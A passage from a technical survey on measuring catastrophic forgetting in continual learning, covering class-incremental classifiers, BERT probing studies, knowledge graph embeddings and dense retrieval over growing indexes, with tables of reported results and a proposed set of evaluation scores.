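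BiC used two numbers per step to raise the final accuracy on the 100 classes from 40.34% to 56.69%, about four fifths of the gain from retraining the whole final layer. On CIFAR-100 it did about as well as two earlier methods, iCaRL and EEIL, but it had an advantage when there were more classes to choose from. On photographs of 10,000 people, added 1,000 at a time, BiC ended at 87.98% accuracy and iCaRL at 65.56%.

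Other methods also address this bias. iCaRL ignores the final layer at test time and assigns an image to the class whose stored images have average features closest to its own. EEIL adds a short round of training with equally many images of every class. LUCIR compares only the directions of the feature and weight vectors, as CLIP does, so classes with longer weight vectors have no advantage. Masana and colleagues found that methods that explicitly correct the bias do better than those that don't.

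None of these repairs supplies the missing comparisons between tasks. Rescaling can't separate a cat from a cow if their features overlap. Wu and colleagues still saw a gap between their retrained final layer and a network trained on everything from the start, and they attribute that gap to the features.

### Text classifiers: loss within tasks and between them

Language models make it easier to examine the two parts, because they start with features learned from a lot of general text. In *Can BERT Refrain from Forgetting on Sequential Tasks?*, Tao, Feng and Zhao (2023) trained BERT, a language model that turns a text into a vector, on one dataset after another. The datasets covered news topics, encyclopedia categories, product and restaurant reviews, and questions by subject, and a single output layer handled all 33 classes. Afterward, BERT can misclassify almost every text from the first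 dataset.

To see what BERT had retained, they froze it and trained a new output layer, called a probe, for each dataset on that dataset's full training data. Across four orders of the datasets, the probes averaged between 75.2% and 76.8%, compared with 78.9% for a model trained on all the datasets at once.

Tao and colleagues therefore distinguish two kinds of forgetting. Intra-task forgetting is losing the ability to tell classes of the same task apart, and BERT had very little of it. Inter-task forgetting is losing the ability to tell one task's classes from another's, and it accounted for most of the collapse. The terms correspond roughly to the two factors of accuracy. As in a masked test, each probe chooses only among its own dataset's classes, but unlike in a masked test, it is also trained again on all the old data. The probes therefore measure what can be recovered from BERT's vectors,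 which may be more than the old outputs would achieve with the task label.

The directions of the text vectors may explain how this happens. Vectors for texts of the same class point in similar directions, so Tao and colleagues described each class as a narrow cone. When BERT moved on from news topics to reviews without any replay, the cones of the news classes rotated into the region occupied by the review classes. But the news cones stayed apart from each other, and texts that had been neighbours mostly remained neighbours. Replaying a few old texts turned the cones back toward their own output weights.

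A second experiment used question answering, where the model marks the start and end of the answer in a passage. All the question datasets share the same outputs, so a new dataset adds no classes to choose among. Scores on the old datasets also fell, but not to zero. Tao and colleagues attribute the larger fall in text classification to its separate outputs for each task.

*Learn or Recall?* (Zheng, Qiu and Ma, 2023) applied probing to class-incremental learning and to models that generate text. One test used CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant that the model has to sort by intent, in 15 steps. Over those steps, the model's own accuracy fell from about 98% to about 10%, close to the 7% or so of the whole that one step would make up. Probe accuracy barely changed after the second step.

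Unlike Tao and colleagues' probes, these probes chose among the classes of all 15 steps from the start, including classes the model had not yet learned. At every step but the last, they had more classes to choose from than the model itself did, so a smaller pool can't explain their success. Their advantage was that they trained on data from every step at once, so they could learn to tell each class from all the others.

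Zheng, Qiu and Ma conclude that the loss lies in the output layer, not in the language model. Image researchers had traced the problem to longer weight vectors for the newest classes. Here the newest classes also scored much higher than the old ones, but their weight vectors were not longer. The old weight vectors had moved away from the directions that suited the texts of their classes, so a correction that only evens out the lengths would not fix the main problem in these models.

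Zheng, Qiu and Ma's remedy is to train the whole model briefly on the first task and then freeze it. They also freeze each task's output weights as soon as the task is finished. If no old data is available, they compare only directions, as LUCIR does. This simple recipe matched or beat more elaborate methods. It depends on features that are good enough from the start, so the result may not carry over to the small networks of the Split MNIST experiments. However, they found that even randomly initialised models of this type kept good features on the easy intent task, though pretraining helped considerably on a harder one.

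### Results from 2026

New methods still start from the collapse to one task's worth of accuracy. In *Prototype Latent World Model Replay for Class-Incremental Learning*, Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested on CIFAR-100 and scored every model on the current pool, meaning all classes seen so far.

| Classes per step | Finetuning, final accuracy | One step's share of the test | Nie and colleagues' method, final accuracy |
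|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.55% | 5% | 31.64% |
| 10 | 9.06% | 10% | 37.06% |
| 20 | 16.96% | 20% | 43.10% |

In each row, finetuning's final accuracy is a little below the share of images that belong to a single step. If all its correct answers were on images from the last step, its accuracy on that step would be 85% to 91%.

Nie and colleagues' method keeps no old images. It passes each image through a frozen network pretrained on ImageNet and stores each class as several average vectors, with a measure of the spread around each. When new classes arrive, it draws random vectors from these stored descriptions and trains a small adapter and the output layer on them together with the new images, so training covers both old and new classes. The old descriptions stay valid because the pretrained network doesn't change.

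Nie and colleagues also report average accuracies of 45.86%, 52.19% and 56.18% for the three step sizes, 13 to 15 points above the final accuracies. Like CLIP's expansion accuracy, such an average usually includes early stages, when there are fewer classes to choose from, so it overstates the finished model's accuracy across all classes.

An overall accuracy can also hide large differences between classes. Tamajo, Dasmahapatra and Attar (2026), in *Understanding Imbalanced Forgetting in Rehearsal-Based Class-Incremental Learning*, measured forgetting for each class separately in networks that replay stored images, with the same number for every old class. Their measure is

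(first accuracy − later accuracy) / first accuracy,

where the first accuracy is the one at the end of the step that introduced the class. A class that falls from 80% to 20% has a forgetting of 0.75, and one that falls from 80% to 76% has 0.05.

They sampled 1,200 training steps on CIFAR-100 and on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, varying the order of the classes, the number of classes per step and the size of the store. The gap in forgetting between the most and the least forgotten class averaged about 0.6 on CIFAR-100 and 0.7 on Tiny-ImageNet. Forgetting was also 0.25 to 0.28 higher on average in the more forgotten half of the classes than in the other half, so the gap doesn't come only from a few extreme classes. In 12% of the steps, the least forgotten class did slightly better than when the network first learned it.

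Some old classes might be forgotten differently from others because they resemble the new classes more closely, as with CLIP's flowers and mammals. An earlier study proposed this and measured the resemblance before each training step by the average score the model gave each old class on images of the new classes. Tamajo and colleagues found that this measure predicted the order of forgetting moderately well at the second training step. At the third step on Tiny-ImageNet, the rank correlation averaged only 0.25 (1 would be a perfect prediction).

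A measure taken during training worked better. A stored sample never represents its class perfectly, so training on it updates the final layer in a slightly different direction than training on all the original images would. Tamajo and colleagues added up how much this difference worked against each class over a whole step. This total's rank correlation with forgetting was 0.86 to 0.88 on CIFAR-100 and 0.56 to 0.68 on Tiny-ImageNet. The correlation doesn't prove causation, but it suggests that storing the same number of images for each class doesn't protect the classes equally.

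Like backward transfer with the current pool, their forgetting formula compares accuracies measured over different numbers of classes. With ten new classes per step, a class from the first step is initially tested in a choice among ten classes, and after the third step in a choice among 30. Masking the outputs for the 20 newer classes in the same trained networks would separate, for each class, the accuracy lost to later training from the accuracy lost to competition with the added classes.

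## Whether the extra loss should count as forgetting

FastKGE keeps its old vectors frozen, yet its MRR on the first ENTITY snapshot falls from 0.332 to 0.179 once all current entities are candidates. Researchers agree on how to compute this loss but disagree on whether the model has forgotten anything. Papers often rank methods by how little they forget, so the definition of forgetting affects which methods look best and which remedies people try.

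### Three views of the same loss

Pons and colleagues count interference as forgetting. In their definition, a model has captured a fact if it scores the fact above every corrupted version built from the entities that exist at the time. The model has forgotten the fact if, after more training, a corrupted version scores at least as high, whether that version uses an old entity or a new one. Someone who asks which country has Paris as its capital used to get France and now gets Italy, and the reason for the change doesn't matter to them.

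Ren and colleagues treat interference as a loss separate from forgetting. They point out that an answer can drop in the ranking while the model still orders all the old entities as before, and that a model can forget while the list of candidates stays the same. They also separate the two because replay and limits on parameter changes protect what a model has already learned but don't directly control how high a new entity scores on an old query.

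A third group argues that the test has become harder. In their survey of image classifiers, Masana and colleagues warn that accuracy on old tasks drops in class-incremental tests partly because the network must choose among more classes, and that this effect wrongly inflates measured forgetting. They therefore use average accuracy as their main score. The survey isn't entirely consistent, though, because it also lists confusion between tasks as a cause of catastrophic forgetting.

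Khademi Nori and Kim (2024), in *Task Confusion and Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Learning*, take this view furthest. They argue that a network can't forget how to tell two tasks apart if it never learned to. They treat a choice among N classes as N(N − 1)/2 choices between two classes. For example, a network that learns cats and dogs first, then rabbits and ducks, has six pairs to tell apart. Training covers cat–dog and rabbit–duck but none of the four pairs that cross the tasks. They define forgetting as a rise in the loss on the pairs within an old task, and they call poor performance on the pairs that cross the tasks "task confusion".

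Pairs of classes from different tasks soon outnumber pairs from the same task. With 100 classes in ten tasks, only 450 of the 4,950 pairs lie within a task. Khademi Nori and Kim prove that a network can do as well as possible on those 450 and still fall short of one trained on everything, provided that the two goals require different parameters. Their definition describes training on one task at a time, but a network with replay sees old and new classes together. It can learn to separate two old tasks and later lose that ability. Most people would call that forgetting, but their definition leaves it out.

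A more general definition supports keeping interference separate from forgetting, at least for models that don't change. Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting is Everywhere*, define forgetting as the loss of information that a learner already had. To measure it, they train the learner on its own predictions as if they were real data, then check whether its later predictions change on average. These data contain nothing new, so any change means the update destroyed information. They prove that a learner that updates exactly by Bayes' rule passes this test.

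Sanati and colleagues also hold that forgetting is a property of the learner, not its environment, and that a justified change of belief doesn't count. Someone who knows one Maria is sure who "Maria" means, and becomes less sure after meeting a second Maria, but has forgotten nothing. By the same reasoning, CLIP forgets nothing when a user adds a class name to its list. FastKGE is less clear, because a new entity's vector is part of the model and is learned in training.

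Separating the losses, as Ren and colleagues do, is the most useful approach for choosing a remedy, while users will notice the total that Pons and colleagues measure. The third view depends on how much accuracy any model would lose on the longer list.

### Cumulative accuracy and cumulative forgetting

Soutif-Cormerais, Masana and colleagues (2021), in *On the importance of cross-task features for class-incremental learning*, proposed a measure of forgetting that keeps the set of classes fixed. Cumulative accuracy for step k is the network's accuracy on the test images from steps 1 to k when it can choose only among the classes from those steps. They repeat this test after every later step with the same images and classes. Cumulative forgetting is the best result minus the latest one, averaged over all values of k before the latest step.

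Suppose a network gets 60% on the first 20 classes immediately after the second step. After the tenth step, it gets 59% on the same images if it chooses among those 20 classes and 35% if it chooses among all 100. Its cumulative forgetting for the second step is one point. The other 24 points of the drop from 60% to 35% come from the added classes.

The test differs slightly from one on the past pool. For an image from step 1, the model chooses among only the classes of step 1 when k is 1, but among the classes of the first five steps when k is 5. The list of candidate classes is therefore fixed for each value of k, although the same image is tested with several lists.

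Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-100 in ten steps of ten classes, and again in 20 steps of five. The network replayed between two and 20 stored images per old class. After each step they froze its features and retrained the final layer on the same number of stored images from each class, to counter the bias toward recent classes. The table compares cumulative forgetting with the classic measure, in which the list of candidate answers grows.

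| Stored images per class | 10 steps, classic | 10 steps, cumulative | 20 steps, classic | 20 steps, cumulative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 81.6 | 4.0 | 86.0 | 6.4 |
| 5 | 69.5 | 1.6 | 74.1 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 56.0 | 0.9 | 49.5 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 28.8 | 0.4 | 39.9 | 0.6 |

With ten steps and 20 images per class, the classic measure suggests that the network has lost more than a quarter of the test images it once got right, while the cumulative measure shows almost no loss. BiC and EEIL, two methods that correct the bias toward new classes, also had fairly stable cumulative accuracy. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues conclude that forgetting isn't the main reason accuracy falls, and they advise against using the classic measure for class-incremental tests.

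Most researchers haven't followed this advice. *Visual Branch is What You Need for CLIP-based Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) still reports the classic measure and takes low values as a sign that a method preserves old classes. Its method computes the classifier from running totals over all classes seen so far. If the image features stay the same, this classifier is identical to one computed from all the data at once, so any forgetting it showed would come from the longer list of candidate answers.

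### How much there was to forget

Low cumulative forgetting can also mean that a network learned little in the first place. For example, a classifier might pick the right class within a task 85% of the time throughout training but choose the task at random. Its accuracy would be 85% on the first ten classes, 42.5% on the first 20 and 8.5% on all 100. Repeating the 20-class test later would give 42.5% again, so its cumulative forgetting would be zero. Its forgetting by the classic measure would be about 18 points. The classifier's near uselessness on the full list can't be inferred from either score.

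The real networks with few stored images resemble this classifier. With five stored images per class and ten steps, cumulative forgetting is only 1.6 points, but final accuracy over all 100 classes is 19.1%. The same training procedure reaches 66.8% if it keeps all the old images.

A second version of the network shows how little these models learned about the differences between tasks. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues trained its features only to separate classes within the same task, leaving the final layer to separate classes from different tasks.

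| Stored images per class, 10 steps | Features trained on all classes together | Features trained within tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19.1% | 20.1% |
| 10 | 31.5% | 27.4% |
| 20 | 40.55% | 34.8% |
| All | 66.8% | 56.6% |

Training on all classes together gained nothing with five images, about six points with 20, and about ten with all images. A network trained with five images has few distinctions between tasks to lose later.

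The figures also give a rough estimate of how much harder the longer list is. In Masana and colleagues' tests, with the same code and type of network, accuracy on the first ten classes was 80.7%. A network that keeps all old images gets 66.8% on 100 classes, so about 14 points of the decline seem to come from the greater difficulty. The network with 20 stored images per class ends another 26 points lower. Having more of the old data could have prevented that second loss, but the cumulative measure puts forgetting at only 0.4 points.

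The estimate is rough because the 80.7% covers only one group of ten classes and comes from a different set of runs. Even so, it supports the third view only in part. The classic measure does count too much of the decline as forgetting, but the harder problem explains only about a third of the decline. Soutif-Cormerais and colleagues attribute much of the rest to a lack of transfer between tasks, since accuracy within each task also rose when the network could store more images.

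For classifiers, averaging over all the steps up to k avoids counting the loss of a bias toward recent classes as forgetting. Suppose a network gets 90% on the second task right after learning it, but only 10% on the first, because it favours recent classes. After the third step, with the list still restricted to the first two tasks, it gets 50% on each. Its accuracy on the second task has dropped 40 points on a fixed list, but its average over both tasks is still 50%, so it has only lost an unwarranted preference for the second task.

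### Pons and colleagues' metric

Researchers on growing knowledge graphs have measured forgetting in many ways or not at all. Of twelve methods that Pons and colleagues reviewed, five came with a numerical measure of forgetting, five with a description or a plot, and two with neither. Pons and colleagues propose a single metric. With T snapshots and the notation for M, it is

CF = Σ wᵢ × [M(T, i, current) − M(i, i, past)] / [(T − i) × M(i, i, past)], summed over i = 1, …, T − 1.

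The numerator is the change in score on the facts of snapshot i, from right after learning them to the end of training. Dividing by M(i, i, past) turns this into a relative change, so a fall from 0.4 to 0.2 counts the same as one from 0.2 to 0.1. Facts from the first of five snapshots go through four later updates and facts from the fourth go through only one, so the formula also divides by T − i to give the change per later snapshot. The weight wᵢ is snapshot i's share of all test facts, excluding those from the last snapshot. A negative result means forgetting.

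For FastKGE on the first ENTITY snapshot, the score falls from 0.332 to 0.179 over four updates:

(0.179 − 0.332) / (4 × 0.332) = −0.115.

The model loses about 11.5% of its original score per update. Under the old test, its final score is still 0.332, so the same calculation gives a loss of zero.

Over all snapshots, FastKGE gets −0.138 on ENTITY. If the test facts are spread over the snapshots in the same proportions as the facts themselves, the first snapshot has a weight of about 0.18 and the other three must average about −0.143, so FastKGE would lose more per update on the later snapshots. Dividing by T − i may partly explain this. Each new candidate ranked above an answer lowers its reciprocal rank by less than the one before, so facts that have gone through many updates tend to have a smaller average loss per update.

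The division also treats all updates as equal. In GraphHigher, the second snapshot adds 938 entities and the fifth adds 7,074. A fact from the fourth snapshot goes through only the fifth update, while a fact from the first goes through updates that add an average of about 3,400 entities each.

A bigger problem is that the metric combines two losses. On the first ENTITY snapshot, finetuning gets −0.143, close to FastKGE's −0.115. Most of finetuning's loss comes from drift, but all of FastKGE's comes from newcomers. A researcher who saw only the two results would have no reason to try different remedies for the two methods.

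The metric also compares a score from a list of 2,909 entities with one from a list of 14,541, without a reference for how much a good model would lose on the longer list. Masana and colleagues raised the same objection to the classic measure. Pons and colleagues do score a jointly retrained model on both pools, but only as a separate comparison of overall results. The metric can't be computed for a retrained model, because a model trained once on everything has no score from right after each snapshot.

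Finally, the metric is a poor guide to which model to use, because it measures how much a score changes, not how high it is. RotatE gets −0.192 on ENTITY and TransR only −0.028, but RotatE's final MRR is much higher.

### Joint retraining as a yardstick

A jointly retrained model has no earlier steps to forget, so whatever it loses on the longer list is due to the list being harder, at least for this kind of model and training. Both Khademi Nori and Kim, and Masana and colleagues, already use joint training as an upper bound. Zhou and colleagues use it to measure intransigence, a model's inability to learn new tasks. The same comparison works for old tasks, as long as the tester scores the retrained model on both pools.

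Write J(i, P) for the retrained model's score on the test items of step i with pool P. Its loss from newcomers is J(i, past) − J(i, current). The continual model's shortfall on the current pool then splits into two parts:

J(i, current) − M(t, i, current) = [J(i, past) − M(t, i, past)] + [interference in the continual model − interference in the retrained model].

The first part is the shortfall already present among old candidates, which includes drift and anything the continual model never learned as well as the retrained one. The second part is the interference beyond what also occurs in the retrained model. Here is a made-up example for the test items of one old step.

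| Model | Past pool | Current pool | Loss from newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual model, right after learning the step | 0.80 | same list | none |
| Continual model, now | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Joint retraining | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.17 |

The continual model lost 0.05 to drift and 0.30 to new candidates. A retrained model also lost 0.17 to new candidates, so 0.13 of the 0.30 looks avoidable. That 0.13 and the 0.07 shortfall among the old candidates add up to the whole 0.20 gap between the two models on the current pool.

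Pons and colleagues' overall results for ENTITY allow the same calculation. Interference from new candidates lowers FastKGE's score by 0.060 and joint retraining's by 0.026, so somewhat less than half of FastKGE's interference also affects a retrained model. The remaining 0.034 accounts for FastKGE going from 0.002 ahead of retraining on the old test to 0.032 behind on the current pool. Pons and colleagues don't list a retraining score for the first snapshot alone, where FastKGE loses most.

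Retraining is a reference point that a continual method can beat, as on FACT, and the shortfall is then negative. A poorly tuned retrained model also makes the continual one look better than it is, so the tester should put about equal effort into tuning both.

Another concern is the compute needed for retraining, which continual learning exists to avoid. A researcher comparing methods needs only one retrained model, at the end of the sequence, and all methods with the same architecture can share it. Someone who can't retrain a very large model even once could retrain a smaller model of the same type to see roughly how much accuracy is lost because the list is longer.

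### Retraining only the last layer

Wu and colleagues used a test that takes less compute. They froze the continual model's features and retrained only the final layer on the data from all steps.

*Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning* (2022) applied the idea to a network that learned CIFAR-10 as two successive tasks. The network's own accuracy on the first task fell from 85% to 63% after it learned the second. A new linear classifier on the same features lost only 5.7%, although the network's training included nothing to prevent forgetting. The damage was mostly in the upper layers, and some early layers became slightly more useful for the first task.

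Lanzillotta, Meier and Hofmann (2025), in *Heads collapse, features stay*, call the fall in the network's own accuracy shallow forgetting and the fall in the new classifier's accuracy deep forgetting. In their experiments on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and CUB200, a collection of bird photographs, storing a small share of the old images prevented most deep forgetting, while shallow forgetting persisted until the network could replay nearly all of them. They attribute this to the final layer, which can separate a few stored images perfectly with many different boundaries, most of which don't match the boundary between the full classes.

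The gap between the two kinds of forgetting was much smaller when each task had its own outputs and the tester named the task. This fits the view that much of the apparent forgetting in classifiers comes from competition between tasks. However, the gap was also large in domain-incremental learning, where the possible answers are the same at every step. A growing list of answers can't explain that gap, so the loss that a new final layer repairs is not the same thing as interference.

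The measure of shallow forgetting also compares accuracies from pools of different sizes in class-incremental runs. To separate the causes, a researcher can score the model with the new final layer on both the past and current pools, as with the other models. If the new layer recovers most of the gap to joint retraining on the current pool, the features are good enough and the researcher should work on the final layer. If it recovers little, the features don't separate old classes from new ones.

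Old facts can sometimes be recovered without a new layer. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) studies small models in which training on new facts first hides the old facts and then, as it continues, brings them back. The paper separates a loss of access that all old facts share from a slower erosion of each one. The setting is deliberately extreme, and the effect is probably weaker on real data. Still, a test in the middle of a training step can give a very different result from one at the end.

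### When a shorter list is the right test

The current pool isn't always the right one to test against. A customer may choose a shop's shoe catalogue before searching, and a phone's settings may indicate that the user is writing in French. Testing such a system against every product or every language would understate its performance. A shorter list is fair in these cases because the system has this information when it answers.

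A user who sends a photograph can choose which catalogue to search but doesn't know which training step covered the item's class. If the tester uses the training step to shorten the list of candidates, the score describes a situation that won't occur in use. Choosing a shoe catalogue doesn't justify using the past pool either, because new shoes are added and compete with the old ones. The right pool is the catalogue's current contents.

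The answer to a question about who governed a country in 1925 can't be someone born later, and a model can use this if the date is part of the question. Ren and colleagues distinguish such temporal models, in which time is part of each fact, from continual ones, in which the snapshots record only the order in which data arrived. Data can arrive in a different order from the events it describes. For example, the Weimar Republic ended in 1933, but a database might not list it until its fourth snapshot. The republic belongs among the candidates for a question about 1925, even though the past pool of an earlier snapshot leaves it out.

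The past pool is needed to distinguish drift from interference, whatever the user's situation. A paper that reports the score on that pool should also report the score on the pool that users will face.

### What to report

For each old step i, a tester can separate the losses with five scores.

1. Right after the model has learned step i, score it on that step's test items against all candidates that exist at that point. This is M(i, i, past).
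2. After the last step t, score the final model on the same items against the same old candidates. This is M(t, i, past), and the difference from the first score is the loss from drift.
3. Score the final model again with all current candidates. This is M(t, i, current), and the difference from the second score is the loss from interference.
4. Train a model of the same type on all the data, tune it with similar care, and score it against the old candidates. This is J(i, past).
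5. Score the retrained model against all current candidates. This is J(i, current).

The filter, the rule for ties and the test items have to be the same throughout. For classifiers, adding cumulative accuracy helps avoid mistaking a fading preference for recent classes for drift. If user choices limit the candidates, the third and fifth scores use the remaining candidates instead of the full current pool.

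Papers should report the five scores and the number of candidates in each pool, not only the differences between scores. A model that never learned a step can have no drift and no interference, but the failure is visible in M(i, i, past). Results for individual steps are also more informative than an average, because the newest step has no newcomers and the oldest has the most.

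## Text search over a growing document collection

A search engine ranks the documents in an index that usually keeps growing. Many search models can rank a new candidate without further training, as CLIP can, so a document added today can displace the answer to an old query even if the model hasn't changed. Researchers who keep training such models test them in quite different ways, and some of the tests can't detect this displacement.

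Dense retrieval works much like CLIP, but with text on both sides. A neural network turns every document into a vector, often of 768 or 1,024 numbers, and the index stores these vectors. The network also turns each query into a vector, and the search returns the documents whose vectors are nearest, usually by cosine similarity.

BM25, an older method that remains a common baseline, scores a document by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. It is useful for comparison because it has no training phase.

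### Separate collections or a single index

A benchmark can let each old query search only the documents of its own dataset (the task pool), or it can put all documents into one index that grows at every step (the current pool). With the task pool, the candidates for an old query never change, so any fall in its score comes from drift.

In *Query Drift Compensation*, Goswami, Wang and colleagues (2025) keep the collections separate. They train one embedding model on five datasets in turn: MS MARCO (web search queries), Natural Questions and HotpotQA (questions about Wikipedia), FEVER (claims to check against Wikipedia) and FiQA (financial questions). Re-embedding millions of old documents after every step takes a lot of computation, so the index keeps the vectors from an earlier version of the model. The newest version computes the query vectors, and this mismatch causes the drift they study.

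To correct for this, they run the new dataset's queries through both the old and the new model after each step and average the change from the old vector to the new one. Subtracting this average from an old query's vector moves it back to roughly where the old model would have put it. The table shows the change in nDCG@10 between learning a dataset and the end of training. This score gives credit for relevant documents in the top ten, with more credit for higher ranks, and a perfect score is 100.

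| Old dataset | Documents searched | Finetuning | With the correction | With the correction and distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS MARCO | 8.8 million | −5.4 | −1.8 | −0.9 |
| Natural Questions | 2.7 million | −4.3 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| HotpotQA | 5.2 million | −12.4 | −4.0 | −3.4 |
| FEVER | 5.4 million | −4.6 | +2.2 | +3.1 |

The corrected and distilled model also ties with joint retraining, both averaging 54.1 over the five datasets. On growing knowledge graphs, several methods matched or beat retraining on the smaller pool but fell behind on the current pool, so this tie might not hold with a shared index.

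Goswami and colleagues consider separate collections the more realistic setting for retrieval. That is reasonable when someone chooses a collection before searching, as with the shoe catalogue, but none of the five collections grows. In a shared index, a FiQA query would compete with about 22 million documents instead of 57,638. The index would also hold vectors from five versions of the model, and each version would need a different correction to the query. Re-embedding everything with the newest model would avoid this, but in their tests it lowered the average to 50.4. They suggest a way to guess a query's dataset from its vector but don't test it.

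In *CREAM* (Son, Kang and colleagues, 2026), documents arrive in ten sessions. Each session replaces the search index instead of extending it, so a query searches only the current session's documents. A session has about 500,000 documents in the version built from StackExchange forums and about 30,000 in the MS MARCO version. The test queries cover one topic that training has just dropped, one that continues and one that is new, so old topics do return. *CREAM* also compares a "shared" and a "disjoint" test. These terms refer to whether the test documents are the same ones the model trains on, not to the two designs above.

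The paper reports no forgetting score and leaves measures of retention to future work. Readers also can't infer forgetting by comparing scores across sessions. On MS MARCO, the share of queries with a correct document in the top five results rises from 57.2% in the first session to 84.1% in the last for the paper's method. BM25 also rises, from 25.0% to 68.1%, so the later sessions must be easier.

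Huynh, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *MixLoRA-DSI*, use generative retrieval, in which a model reads a query and writes out a document's identifier instead of comparing vectors at search time. Each identifier is a code of eight parts, with 2,048 options for each part. Adding a document means training the model to produce its code, which can make the model forget what it learned earlier. Their method limits this forgetting by freezing the pretrained network and adding small trainable modules when the new documents look unfamiliar.

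Huynh and colleagues start with 90% of a collection, add the rest in four equal steps and then retest the queries from every step. On Natural Questions, Recall@10 (the share of correct documents that appear in the first ten results) on the initial queries fell from 83.0% to 18.3% with plain finetuning, and from 80.5% to 66.1% with their method. Their forgetting score, an average over the older steps, was 47.7 points for finetuning and 13.0 for their method. On MS MARCO, the two scores were 53.6 and 16.5. They don't state whether old queries search only the old documents or all of them, but the results for a model that never changes show which.

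### Fixed retrievers as a control

Besides their generative models, Huynh and colleagues tested BM25 and DPR (Dense Passage Retriever), a widely used dense model. They trained DPR on the initial 90% of the documents and then froze it. They call this zero-shot retrieval because DPR gets no training on the later documents. The table shows the scores on the initial queries, with MRR calculated from only the first ten results.

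| Collection and retriever | Recall@10 at the start | Recall@10 after four additions | MRR at the start | MRR after four additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, BM25 | 61.3 | 60.5 | 42.4 | 41.4 |
| Natural Questions, DPR | 70.4 | 69.6 | 51.7 | 50.7 |
| MS MARCO, BM25 | 39.8 | 38.4 | 19.1 | 18.2 |
| MS MARCO, DPR | 53.2 | 51.6 | 26.0 | 24.6 |

DPR's scores on the initial queries fell as the collection grew, even though neither the query vectors nor the document vectors changed. If those queries had searched only the initial documents, the scores would have stayed exactly the same, so they must have searched a single growing index in which the added documents compete with the initial ones. On MS MARCO, DPR lost 5% of its MRR when the index grew by 11%. Huynh and colleagues take the falls as a sign that forgetting is unavoidable in a growing collection. Under the narrower definitions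 discussed earlier, DPR's whole loss counts as interference rather than forgetting.

On the initial Natural Questions queries, Huynh and colleagues' method lost 14.4 points of recall, while DPR, the control, lost 0.8. If new documents hurt both models about equally, nearly all of the 14.4 points come from training. But new documents may hurt the generative model more, because they reuse the same codes as old ones and the model could confuse them more easily. Scoring the finished model a second time, with the newer identifiers blocked, would separate the loss caused by training from the loss caused by new documents.

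BM25 is a less clean control because its word weights depend on the collection. In one common version, a word that occurs in n of N documents has the weight

ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5) / (n + 0.5)).

BM25 gives rarer words more weight. Suppose an index has 10,000 documents, of which 10 contain "vaccine" and 100 contain "storage". "Vaccine" then has a weight of 6.9 and "storage" 4.6, so for the query "vaccine storage", a document with only the first word ranks above a similar one with only the second. If the index gains another 10,000 documents, of which 2,000 contain "vaccine" and 100 contain "storage", the weight of "vaccine" drops to 2.3 while that of "storage" stays at 4.6. The old document with only "storage" now ranks above the one with only "vaccine". BM25's drop in retrieval accuracy as the collection grows therefore reflects both competition from new documents and a reordering of the old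 ones.

The reordering can also improve results. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), a benchmark of questions that require long research, includes a test that grows its collection from about 100,000 documents to 9.77 million. BM25's nDCG@10 rose from 1.6 to 3.1, probably because a larger collection gives better estimates of how rare each word is. Qwen3-Embed-8B, a dense model whose score for a document doesn't depend on the rest of the pool, fell from 20.3 to 16.4.

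### Index size

*The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes* (Reimers and Gurevych, 2020) gives the standard account of why dense retrieval gets worse in large indexes. It starts from the earlier survival formula, in which each wrong document has the same independent chance p of scoring above the right one, and adds a link between p and the number of dimensions. If all vectors are points on a sphere around the origin, a right document with a cosine similarity of 0.5 to the query sits at an angle of 60 degrees from it. In two dimensions the sphere is a circle, and a random point lands closer to the query than the right document one time in three. In three dimensions the chance is one in four, and it keeps falling as dimensions are added.

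They tested this on real text by starting with an index that held only the right passages for 6,980 MS MARCO queries, then adding random passages in stages. Some of their dense models were also trained on hard negatives, wrong passages that resemble the right one. The table gives MRR over the top ten results, multiplied by 100.

| Retriever | 10,000 passages | 100,000 | 1 million | 8.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
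| BM25 | 79.9 | 63.9 | 40.1 | 17.6 |
| Dense, 768 dimensions, no hard negatives | 89.0 | 71.1 | 42.2 | 17.3 |
| Dense, 128 dimensions, hard negatives | 90.3 | 77.9 | 54.5 | 27.3 |
| Dense, 768 dimensions, hard negatives | 91.5 | 79.4 | 56.1 | 28.6 |

The dense model without hard negatives leads BM25 by nine points in the smallest index and trails it slightly in the largest. Increasing the embedding dimension from 128 to 768 adds 1.2 points at full index size, while training on hard negatives adds 11.2, so dimension matters less than the theory might suggest.

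The table also accounts for the size of DPR's loss on MS MARCO. The best dense model loses 27.5 points as the index grows 8.8-fold from 1 million passages. If equal percentage growth always lowers the score by the same number of points, 11% more passages should lower it by about 1.3 points, close to the 1.4 that DPR lost.

Reimers and Gurevych ran a second test, adding strings of random letters to the index instead of real passages. For the best dense model, a random string outranked the right passage on 2.1% of queries with 100,000 strings in the index and on 7.0% with 100 million. This never happened with BM25. If every string had the same independent chance on every query, a thousandfold increase in strings would have made the model fail on nearly all queries. As with the uneven classifier described earlier, a minority of queries is vulnerable and the rest are fairly safe. Strings also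 ranked first more often when they looked like real documents. DPR ranked one first for 0.5% of questions when both the title and the paragraph were random, and for 12.1% when a random paragraph had a real Wikipedia title.

*CoRECT* (Caspari, Dinzinger and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models on up to 100 million passages. Each of its 65 queries has exactly ten relevant passages, and the 100 most confusable irrelevant ones are in the index at every size, so only random passages are added as the index grows. The table gives Recall@100.

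| Model | Dimensions | 10,000 passages | 1 million | 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 1,024 | 84.2% | 75.4% | 50.8% |
| Jina V3 | 1,024 | 83.9% | 71.4% | 44.2% |
| Snowflake V2 | 768 | 82.0% | 74.9% | 53.4% |
| Snowflake V1 | 768 | 80.3% | 71.7% | 50.9% |

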